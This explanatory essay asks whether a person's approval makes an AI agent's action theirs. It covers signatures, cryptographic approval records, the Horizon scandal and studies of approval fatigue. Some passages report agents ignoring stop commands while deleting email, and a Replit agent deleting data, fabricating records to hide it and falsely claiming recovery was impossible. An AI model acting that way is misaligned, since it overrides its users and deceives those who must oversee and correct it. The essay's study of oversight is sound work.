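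The premise about refusal faces an objection based on Harry Frankfurt's 1969 argument that people can be responsible for what they did even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose a fault in the AI agent would have sent the order whatever Mira clicked. She didn't know about the fault, and she read the order and approved it because she wanted the gloves. She couldn't have prevented the purchase, but she endorsed it for her own reasons. Frankfurt's argument seems to refute the premise as worded.

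An approval reveals little about what the approver wanted if she knew that refusing would change nothing or would harm her. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, reports that Amazon set its engineers a target of using the company's AI coding tool in at least 80 percent of their work each week. An engineer under such a target can reject one suggestion but can't easily reject the tool. Huang also describes a researcher at Meta who let an AI agent sort her email and told it not to act without her approval. It began deleting messages in bulk and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, so she had to end the program by hand. She had given the agent access to her mailbox, but it would be unreasonable to treat the deletions as her own actions.

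Most real disputes are likely to be about scope. Reading an approval literally would cover actions the approver would have rejected at once, while reading it by her purpose would let her disown any result she dislikes by saying she never meant it. A workable test between the two is whether a sensible employee who knew the clinic and was given the same words would have thought the action was covered. The same test applies to timing. If Mira approves an order on Monday and the AI agent sends it on Friday, after the usual gloves have arrived from elsewhere, the order still matches the words of her approval, but her reason for approving it no longer holds.

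With these changes to the premises, the purchase in version 1 is Mira's. She was entitled to make it, she saw everything that mattered, and she could have said no. The order broke her own €500 limit, but a specific approval normally overrides the same person's general rule, at least if she realised she was making an exception. Her mistake about the gloves doesn't change this, just as a shopper who brings home the wrong size has still made the purchase. If she didn't notice the total, the purchase is less fully hers, though she still has to explain why she clicked to approve it.

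In version 2 no one approved any order, so the argument can apply only to Mira's instruction and her spending rule. A sensible employee would not have thought they covered gloves the clinic couldn't use, let alone ten deliveries of them. Mira therefore did not choose the orders, although she started the purchasing and her partner will reasonably ask her about it first. In version 3 her own decisions were to reorder the usual gloves, which is not what happened, and to answer a question that was too vague to answer.

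### Whether approving is the same as doing

Suppose a city planning officer approves the drawings for a house. She was entitled to decide, the builder built exactly what she saw, she understood it, she could have refused, and the work kept to the terms of the permit. All five premises are true, but she didn't build the house, so the argument as stated is invalid.

The argument lacks a premise about whose project it was. The planning officer removed an obstacle to someone else's plan, whereas Mira had the gloves bought in her name. Companies that use AI agents can easily confuse these two kinds of approval, because people give both by clicking the same button. A security reviewer who clears another team's database change is much more like the planning officer than Mira, so she answers for the quality of her review and the team answers for the change.

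Even when an action is taken in the approver's name, approving it is closer to doing it for some actions than for others. Making a purchase or a promise is largely a matter of agreeing to something. Mira's approval supplies that agreement, much as signing a letter typed by a secretary makes it the signer's letter. Deleting a database, however, is a change in a machine that can happen without anyone's agreement. Someone who approves the deletion has decided that it should happen and can be asked why, but the software may carry it out in ways her decision didn't cover.

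An approver also thinks about different things than a shopper does. If Mira had shopped herself, she would have looked at several gloves and rejected some. As an approver, she saw one proposal, selected by the software. If someone asks her why these gloves, she may only be able to say that they came up and the price looked acceptable. That is a reason to approve the order, but hardly a reason to choose those gloves over others.

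### What the developer and deployer still have to answer for

Mira can take on responsibility without reducing the companies' responsibility. She can be fully responsible for the decision to buy while the deployer is fully responsible for the prompt it gave her. In version 1, it is also fair to ask the developer why its model proposed the wrong gloves.

Hobbes held that an actor who does wrong on the author's command avoids breaking the moral law only if the actor had already promised to obey. This doesn't excuse the companies, because a deployer has made no promise to Mira to sell her badly designed software. Hobbes also used the term "sureties" for people who own another's action conditionally, by undertaking to perform if the other fails to. A deployer that offered refunds for mistaken purchases would roughly be a surety, but the order would still be just as much Mira's.

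Her approval does remove one complaint. In version 1 she can't accuse the deployer of letting its AI agent spend her money without asking.

### When many approvals add up to something nobody approved

Huang argues that the worst failures come from a mismatch between levels. People state a task in ordinary language, security settings allow or block single operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A log could show 47 approvals, each for a reasonable step, without showing what the steps would lead to together.

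Huang's main example is Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who spent days building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He set limits and wrote the important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, according to Fortune as cited by Huang, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and fabricated 4,000 user records to hide the damage. It also falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered.

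The case doesn't show approvals adding up. Lemkin had asked for an application and forbidden certain things, and Huang doesn't claim that Lemkin approved the deletion piece by piece. The deletion fell outside Lemkin's commission, so on the five-premise argument it was not his action. This conclusion doesn't require a theory of levels.

Suppose, in a variation on version 2, that the AI agent asked Mira before each of the ten orders, and each time she saw four boxes for €480 and said yes. Every order is then hers, but she never decided to buy 40 boxes, and approving each part of something is not the same as approving the whole. Her partner might reply that she could have added up the orders. That is fair if all ten requests came in one week, but much less fair if they were spread over months among hundreds of others. If ten employees each approved one order, none of them was in a position to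 add them up, and whoever divided up the approvals that way has to answer for the total.

A better prompt would help here. The tenth request could have told Mira that the clinic had already ordered 36 boxes for €4,320.

A more ambitious remedy comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose "contract-first decomposition", under which nobody hands over a task unless its outcome can be verified precisely. It works in steps:

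1. The delegator, who may be a person or another AI agent, asks whether there is a reliable way to check the result.
2. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator splits the task into smaller ones.
3. The splitting continues until each piece fits an available check, such as a mathematical proof or an automated test of a piece of code.
4. The delegator writes a specification with roles, limits on resources and a schedule for progress reports, and only then assigns the work.

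They want stricter controls on actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or emailing an outsider. For matters of taste, such as designing a logo, they expect a human to keep giving feedback.

For Mira, the specification might be "between 10 and 20 boxes of our usual gloves on the shelf, for no more than €1,000 a month". A program could check that against the stock list and the bank account, and it would have caught the wrong gloves after the first delivery. The proposal therefore makes her decide on a result, which a limit per order cannot do.

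Splitting a task until every piece is checkable could bring the original problem back, because ten verified pieces can still add up to an unwanted whole unless someone also keeps checking the whole. Tomašev and colleagues accept that minor, predictable and short tasks may skip the procedure, since it would take more effort than the task justifies. A single €480 glove order might well qualify, and so might each of the next nine, so all ten could skip it. The AI agent must also be unable to manipulate the check. In Lemkin's case, fabricated records could have passed a test that only counted records.

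Huang also concludes from the proposal that if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the instruction has granted a licence instead of delegating a task. Huang then asks who bears responsibility under a licence. Hobbes held that people who give a representative authority "without stint" own everything he does, and that only those who set limits own less. On this view, an open-ended licence would make the user own more of what the agent does. But a vague instruction still has limits. "Keep the clinic stocked" has no formal specification, yet any employee would know that it excludes useless gloves.

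### Signatures that already mean "I answer for this"

Mira clicked without any statement of what that committed her to. Some professions have spent years working out what a signature commits the signer to, and have had to decide what happens when AI does part of the work.

Developers who submit patches (proposed code changes) to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. By adding it, they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that AI agents must not add this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, sign, and take full responsibility. An AI assistant that finds a bug must, with rare exceptions, also write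 the fix, but it must never send anything itself. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers, where human accountability was the non-negotiable point.

The certificate covers only where code came from, so a person could truthfully sign it without knowing what the code does. The duties to review the code and take responsibility for it address this.

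The rule also used to require patches written with AI to carry an "Assisted-by" line naming the model. In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the name with "LLM", for large language model, because naming products gave their makers free advertising. Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the lines. Another developer, quoted in a message by Pinchart (2026), in *coding-assistants*, wanted the line to record how much the AI had been involved, with options up to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

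About a tenth of changes carried the AI tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the maintainers agreed on 8 October to drop the tag, and it is gone from the current text. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that it matters whether developers understand their code, not which tool they used. The project no longer records whether AI helped but still requires a human signature, which is consistent if the purpose is to know whom to ask. But a signed patch doesn't show whether its submitter understands it, so the project depends on reviewers to judge that. Some of that reviewing is now automated. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes several AI models checking each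 patch.

The kernel's practice also supports the point that one person can take responsibility for a change without reducing anyone else's. Maintainers who pass a patch along add their own sign-off below the author's. Brauner's proposal carried his signature and Corbet's, with the reviewers named on separate lines.

In American federal courts, lawyers can be penalized for signing a filing without checking it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each filing, and whoever presents it certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Peter LoDuca signed a filing without checking the court decisions it cited, which ChatGPT had invented when his colleague Steven Schwartz used it for research. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood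 by the decisions after others questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but held that lawyers must ensure that their filings are accurate.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated. He said he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve them, and filed the result without reading it. What he had approved in his own mind differed from what he filed, so under the five-premise argument he could say the false quotations weren't his. The court didn't need to dispute this, because a lawyer who signs a brief promises that he has checked it, and he had broken that promise regardless of who wrote the quotations.

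A signature differs from a plain approval because the signer also vouches for having checked the contents. The signer is therefore answerable for that checking as well as for the decision, and saying they didn't know the contents amounts to admitting they didn't check, which doesn't excuse them.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* states that the names under an article's title identify who is directly responsible for it. It requires that an author must contribute substantially to the research, help draft or revise the text, give final approval of the published version, and agree to be accountable for the work. A head of department who only approves a paper is therefore not its author.

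Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, a publisher's policy adapted from the ICMJE's, does not allow AI tools to be credited as authors, however much they write, because a tool cannot be accountable for a work's accuracy, integrity or originality. Under the policy, humans are responsible for whatever they submit and, unlike kernel developers, must disclose how they used AI. The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026) notes that the ICMJE's 2026 revision gives AI its own section, which covers editors and reviewers as well as authors.

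The same revision also addresses academic authors who sometimes put their names to studies whose data a sponsor controls. Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* describes long-standing concern about these authors' limited access to the data. ICMJE (2026) now states that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results, and that editors may ask which authors had access. Anyone who must answer for a result needs to be able to inspect what it is based on. The prompt "Reorder gloves?" gave Mira nothing to inspect, and small print making her responsible for the order would not have changed that.

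## How an approval is recorded so that others can check it

Suppose Mira tells her partner, three months after the order in version 1, that she never approved it. The deployer then produces a log line reading "10:02, approved by Mira". The deployer wrote that line, keeps the log, and might have to refund the order if the line were false. To check the line, the partner needs evidence that the deployer could not have produced alone.

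### A record of the glove order, step by step

UT Austin's lecture for programmers, *Authorization you build*, explains how a program can tie a person's approval to one exact action. The same method works for the gloves, with a signed receipt from the supplier added at the end.

The program first records every important detail of the order: the product, the quantity (40 boxes), the price (€120 a box), the supplier, the delivery address, and the conditions under which the order makes sense, such as fewer than five boxes in stock. In the lecture's example, a request to publish a quiz lists the students, the opening and closing times, and the condition that nobody has attempted it yet. Without this step, Mira would have no specific order to approve, and the AI agent could choose the quantity after she had approved.

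Next, the program computes a hash of this text. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing 40 to 41 gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write two different orders with the same hash. Anyone who later holds a copy of the order can therefore recompute the hash and check whether even one character has changed. Without the hash, Mira's approval would refer only to "the glove order", and someone could change the quantity afterwards. But a hash shows only whether two copies match, not whether the order was for the right gloves.

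Nobody can read an order from its fingerprint, so the program has to show Mira the order itself. This is the weakest step, because no calculation can prove what appeared on her screen. If faulty software displayed four boxes and asked her to sign the fingerprint of an order for 40, the record would show nothing wrong. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard that Google started for purchases by AI agents, tries to reduce this risk. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary program code, with no language model involved, to show the order and collect the signature, and it treats the AI agent itself as a potential attacker.

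Mira then signs the fingerprint. Her phone holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have, much like the secrets and public identifiers in Horton. The phone combines the private key and the fingerprint into a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the matching private key for this exact fingerprint. Without a signature, anyone who can write to the log could falsely add "approved by Mira". Someone trustworthy, such as her bank, also has to confirm that the public key is hers. Otherwise, the signature shows only that some unknown person agreed.

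Mira's signature should cover more than the fingerprint. In UT Austin's example, an approval names the approver, expires after 15 minutes and contains a random number that the system accepts only once. Without that number, the AI agent could submit the same approval ten times and buy 400 boxes, and each order would match what Mira signed.

Just before sending the order, the program recomputes the fingerprint, confirms that the approval is still fresh and unused, and rechecks the conditions. If the clinic now has enough gloves, the stock condition fails, and the program has to stop and prepare a new request. Without this check, the AI agent could send an order that Mira no longer needs.

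Finally, the supplier uses its own key to sign a receipt containing the fingerprint of the order it accepted. If that matches the fingerprint Mira signed, the supplier received the order she approved. Without the receipt, only the AI agent's own report would connect her approval with the delivery, and according to UT Austin's lecture, such a report is not evidence. The receipt doesn't prove that the right boxes arrived, but the partner can check that in the storeroom.

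The partner can now conclude that someone used Mira's key to approve exactly this order, and that the supplier accepted the same one. The record still doesn't show whether Mira noticed that the total exceeded her limit. The designers could add "This exceeds your limit of €500" to the text she signs. She might still overlook the warning, but it would be hard for her to claim she wasn't warned.

Such a record can also protect the approver. In version 3, Mira would have signed the fingerprint of a two-word question, "Reorder gloves?" That fingerprint would not match the fingerprint of an order for 40 boxes, so the program should not send the order. If the order went through anyway, Mira could prove that the prompt contained only those two words.

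### When one AI agent passes work to another

Suppose Mira's AI agent hands the ordering to a second AI agent, the buyer. Mira will not be there to approve the purchase, so she signs a grant in advance that allows spending at most €500 in total on gloves from two named suppliers until Friday. The grant contains her AI agent's public key. Her AI agent then signs a narrower grant that contains the buyer's public key and allows spending at most €480 on gloves from one of those suppliers until Wednesday.

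The buyer sends both grants with its order. The supplier checks that Mira's key signed her grant, her AI agent's key signed the buyer's grant, and the buyer's key signed the order. Otherwise, a stranger could attach Mira's grant to an order of their own. The supplier also checks that no limit in the buyer's grant is higher than in Mira's, so that the buyer can't have more authority than Mira gave.

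Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, builds this rule into a program that controls what AI agents may do on their owner's computer. Only a human can create an AI agent there, and an agent can pass on only part of whatever authority it has left. The words "has left" matter. If Mira's AI agent gave two buyers €500 each, each grant would be within her limit, but together they would allow twice as much. Zhang's program adds up what an agent has already used and what it has reserved, and keeps the sum within the budget. (The budgets count computing effort instead of money, but the arithmetic is the same.)

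This works because one program keeps the running total. If two suppliers each receive a valid chain for €500, neither can see the other's orders, so a bank or some other shared service would have to keep the total.

A valid chain can still contain a mistake. If Mira's AI agent asks the buyer for "the cheapest gloves" and leaves out "the usual ones", the limits shrink correctly but the clinic still gets the wrong gloves. With signed instructions, the partner could see where the words changed and at least know whose software to ask about. AP2 doesn't yet cover such cases because its current specification excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another.

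### Two worlds with the same log

Without Mira's signature, the partner has only the deployer's record, "10:02, approved by Mira". In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) uses a proof to explain why such a record can't by itself establish that Mira approved the action.

Suppose the deployer's records contain a line saying that Mira approved an action at 10:02. The deployer's software would write that line if she clicked, but a fault in the software, or an employee covering one up, could produce the same line if nobody clicked. An auditor who reads only those records has to give the same verdict in both cases. Either "Mira approved" or "Mira did not approve" would be wrong in one of them, so an auditor who must never be wrong can only answer that the records leave the question undecided.

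The deployer can't solve this by signing its own log, since it would sign the same line whether or not it was true. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so a later change to an entry breaks the links after it. But the chain can't reveal that an entry was false when written, or that an action was never logged. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

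Mira's signature lets the partner tell whether she approved the action, because the deployer doesn't have her private key. If nobody clicked to approve, the deployer should have no valid signature to show the partner.

Disproving a claim about approvals usually takes less evidence than supporting one. Zhao imagines a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The firm's policy requires any email with an attachment to have an advance grant from a separate server, naming the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. On 6 March the AI agent emails a document to a press address. The chat window logs a confirmation under an employee's account, but the server's log, which is complete, contains no grant. This one email is enough to disprove the firm's claim that its emails in March followed the policy, even though the employee may well have wanted to send it.

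To support the claim, the auditor would need a grant for every such email and a reason to believe that the list is complete. In one variation, the AI agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. In another, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its files. Zhao argues that the auditor must not report a violation in that case, because the grant may have existed.

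These verdicts are stricter than most people need. Zhao's auditor may call a claim supported only if it is true in every world that fits the records, whereas a civil court asks which account is more likely. If the deployer's software has very rarely logged a false approval, a line recording Mira's approval is decent evidence that she clicked. The weight of that evidence depends on how reliable the software is, which the partner can't learn from the line itself.

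The proof also depends on assumptions that can fail. Zhao assumes that independent records are accurate, and that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's holder.

### Who writes the record

According to *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), most companies that monitor AI agents collect the record from inside the agent's own system. Such a record can include the prompts, the model's stated reasoning and its choice of tools, which the supplier never sees. It is the best place to look to find out why the software chose the wrong gloves. But a fault or an attacker that misdirects the agent can also change what the agent logs.

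Zhang's design moves the log into a separate program that the AI agent can't alter. But an owner with full control of the computer can still stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the log. So a log on Mira's own machine would help her find out what her AI agent did, but it would do much less to convince a partner who suspects her.

Figuera proposes that the service receiving a request should write the receipt. The system, called Sello, works like this:

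1. Mira's AI agent shows the supplier an access token that contains Mira's public key.
2. The supplier handles the order and writes a receipt with the type of action, the fingerprints of the request and the reply, the result and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only Mira can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
4. Mira later looks up the receipts for her token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

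If the AI agent had logged only one of the ten orders in version 2, the supplier's receipts would have revealed the other nine. Creating a receipt took about half a millisecond on a laptop, so computing time is hardly an obstacle.

Receipts from the supplier can't show that Mira approved anything, however, because the supplier never saw her screen. Figuera acknowledges other gaps. An AI agent that uses no participating service leaves no receipts, a service could conspire with the company that runs the agent, and the operator of the public log could withhold some receipts. Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The comparison with rival systems deserves some caution because it comes from Sello's author. Figuera describes one rival, Signet, as letting the receiving server sign with its own key, but scores it as lacking that feature.

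AP2 adds the missing evidence of approval through mandates, which are signed authorisations for a purchase. The seller signs the final basket, and a checkout mandate ties the user's approval to the fingerprint of that basket. A payment mandate authorises payment for the same basket. The seller and the payment companies then return signed receipts. In a dispute, someone can recompute the fingerprints and check that all four documents refer to the same purchase. AP2 can also be used within a wider shopping standard called the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP's guide to doing this, *AP2 Mandates*, also requires the shopping platform to check the seller's signature before it shows the user the basket.

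Users who won't be present for a purchase can sign an "open" mandate that sets limits, and the AI agent then signs the final purchase with its own key. To prevent the agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, the specification bars it from presenting another purchase until it has received a rejection. If the parties in version 2 had followed this rule, Mira's first signature would have bought only four boxes. But the rule is an instruction to the agent, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it would be safer for a payment company to enforce the limit too.

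The current version of AP2 is v0.2. Google released it on GitHub when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the donation to 28 April 2026. Two FIDO working groups are now turning the specification into a formal standard. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. Both companies know how card disputes work, but they also have a financial stake in what counts as evidence.

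Mastercard contributed a related record of user instructions called Verifiable Intent. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live purchase in which an AI agent used it to buy a cup of coffee. The purchase shows that the parts can work together, but it doesn't test the record in a dispute, because the buyer wanted the coffee.

AP2 also permits arrangements that would bring back the two-worlds problem. One company may play several or all of the roles, so the company that runs the AI agent could also run the screen and issue the payment credential. According to UCP's guide, the key that verifies a mandate can belong to the shopping platform instead of the user. The seller then has the platform's signed statement that Mira approved. The seller can use it to hold the platform to that claim, but the platform could have signed it without her involvement.

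### What a valid signature leaves open

As with a password, a valid signature shows only that someone used Mira's key. The receptionist might have picked up Mira's unlocked phone, or Mira might have given her credentials to the AI agent. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), a report from a FIDO conference, notes that a US government cybersecurity centre has seen people oversharing their credentials with AI agents.

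At the same conference, Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove recommended binding a biometric to the account. If Mira had to scan her face with her phone before each signature, the receptionist would find it much harder to sign. But the scan wouldn't show what Mira understood, and it wouldn't help if the screen had shown her the wrong order. Dominic Forrest of iProov raised a similar concern about AI agents, which can present a valid passkey (a key pair that replaces a password) even though nobody has verified the user's specific intent.

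Cryptographers call a signature non-repudiable when its maker can't plausibly deny having made it, but that doesn't establish liability. Mira can admit that the key is hers and still argue that someone else held the phone or that the prompt misled her, and a court would have to decide whether that matters. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), who want to stop owners from disclaiming what their AI agents do, overstate the effect of a signature when they write in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that signed delegation creates "non-repudiable liability".

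A perfect signature is also of little use if the instruction is vague. In October 2026 American Express published a framework for recording what customers ask AI agents to buy. The company has promised to protect eligible customers in future from charges caused by an AI agent's error. But ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that claims may fail if the request was subjective or impossible to verify, such as "best" or "really nice". "Keep the clinic stocked" probably has the same problem. Mira might be able to prove that she gave the instruction, but not that the order broke it.

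### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The record can also be wrong. In 1999 the UK's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran those branches, were responsible for making the cash match Horizon's figures. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from them and often prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010 for stealing about £74,000 that she had not taken.

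Hundreds of subpostmasters eventually sued. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

The rules of evidence had made the convictions easier to obtain. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, after the Law Commission recommended this. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Defendants therefore had to find signs of a fault,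 but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error reports. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing how criminal courts treat evidence from software.

The presumption has a reasonable purpose, because many simple cases would become slow and expensive if prosecutors had to prove afresh that every till and phone network worked. But it suits a simple device better than a large program that fails only under unusual conditions. It also assumes exactly what Zhao argues a log can't supply. A theft and a software fault could leave the same shortfall on Horizon, and the subpostmasters had no independent record to show which had occurred.

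Signatures would have solved only part of the problem. If each subpostmaster had signed the branch's entries with a private key, a change Fujitsu made remotely would have lacked that signature. But a bug that miscalculated the balance would have produced a wrong figure with a valid fingerprint, and the subpostmaster might have signed it.

An approval record is much simpler than a national accounting system, so it should contain fewer faults. Still, if a court presumed that the deployer's software worked, it would accept the line "approved by Mira" unless she could cast doubt on it. To do that, she would need to know which version of the software was running, which errors the deployer had already found, and whether other customers had disputed similar approvals. The deployer holds this information, so a fair check of the record depends on the deployer's duty to disclose it.

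### What the records reveal about people

An approval record with enough detail to settle a dispute can also reveal private information about the people in it. For example, someone who reads a clinic's orders may be able to guess what its patients suffer from.

AP2 limits this by splitting the information. The seller needs the basket, while the payment companies need the amount and the basket's fingerprint. A payment company with the supplier's catalogue could still work out the order from the fingerprint by hashing likely orders until one matched. AP2 therefore hashes the basket together with the seller's signature, and requires a kind of signature that contains a random element, so guessing the order isn't enough. When an AI agent buys within limits set in advance, it must disclose only the limits that the other party needs to check.

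Sello encrypts its receipts, but anyone can see which service signed each one and a reference derived from the AI agent's token. An outsider could notice that the same unknown customer dealt with a supplier of cancer drugs every Monday. Mira couldn't remove this trace later because the public log keeps its entries. Zhang's design avoids the problem by keeping the log on the owner's computer, but this makes the log less convincing to others. Depositing a fingerprint of the whole log with an outsider would make it more convincing, since others could detect later edits without seeing the entries, though they couldn't detect an order left out from the start.

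Zhao recommends that an independent record keep only the fields needed for a check, with limits on who can see them and for how long. This is sensible for routine checks, but nobody knows in advance what information a dispute will require. The Horizon defendants, for example, needed error reports that were not part of their branch accounts.

Evidence about what Mira understood would be the most intrusive to collect. The deployer could log how long the order stayed on her screen and whether she scrolled down to the total, which might help her partner judge whether she had read the order. But this would mean monitoring her every time she approved a purchase, and if the clinic later gave the task to the receptionist, the receptionist would have little power to refuse the monitoring.

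## Whether people who approve are really deciding

Even a perfect record of Mira's click in version 1 of the glove order would not show whether she had noticed the total, but researchers can measure how often people in her position look before they click. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published such a test, along with usage figures from Claude Code, its AI agent for writing and running software.

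### One dangerous command among many ordinary ones

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how people respond to these requests. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

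Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve a dangerous command. An automated check built on a language model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the check let through. The other 110 would have got past both.

About 17% of testers refused the planted command when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw one planted command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main explanation for the approvals, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

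In Anthropic's usage data from real work, users approve 97% of single permission requests. This doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands are safe and someone who read every request might approve just as many. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Rejecting a plan often just means asking for a better one, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Still, people clearly can say no when asked about something they can judge. A plan describes what the AI agent intends to do before it starts, while a single command is often technical and interrupts other work.

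The two approval rates give a rough idea of how little a click reveals. Suppose 10 commands in every 1,000 are dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe ones and 86% of the dangerous ones. Then about 9 in every 1,000 approved commands are dangerous, so the human review has removed almost none of the risk. (This mixes ordinary users with paid testers, so the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight.)

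Many users had already stopped deciding case by case. Anthropic reports that 62% had switched approval requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

There are good reasons for caution about the study. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Each session had only one planted request, so the study measured how people handle a rare danger, not how well they recognise danger in general. Anthropic was also explaining a change to its own product, which it promotes as a way for customers to get more work done. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted that constant requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check would have missed 11% of the commands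 and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

### How people supervise AI agents elsewhere

People are much better at spotting dangerous commands when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an AI agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, and the point of the game was to spot them. Over more than 40,000 runs, the average player missed one threat in three, and 7% of players approved everything. This was not a controlled study, but it suggests that many of Anthropic's testers could have recognised a dangerous command if they had been looking for one.

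Plain wording may help too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action separately approved 40% of the seven, so they refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did. However, an action outside the task isn't necessarily dangerous. Nearly nine in ten approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and someone may really decide to approve that call because they're glad of it, even though they never asked for it.

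Another group in the same experiment first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and for 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask", which kept the decision with them. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. The comparison with the other groups isn't clean, because Yan recruited extra participants for this group alone and its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, so that feeling is poor evidence that they were actually in control.

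Developers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. An AI agent that learned from Mira's clicks could treat requests she approved because she was tired as standing permission.

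Ignorance of the risks and general carelessness don't seem enough to explain why developers approve AI agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) studied 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an AI agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to rule out chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with AI agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used AI agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more of it than others for six of the seven types of action. These figures are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

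Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

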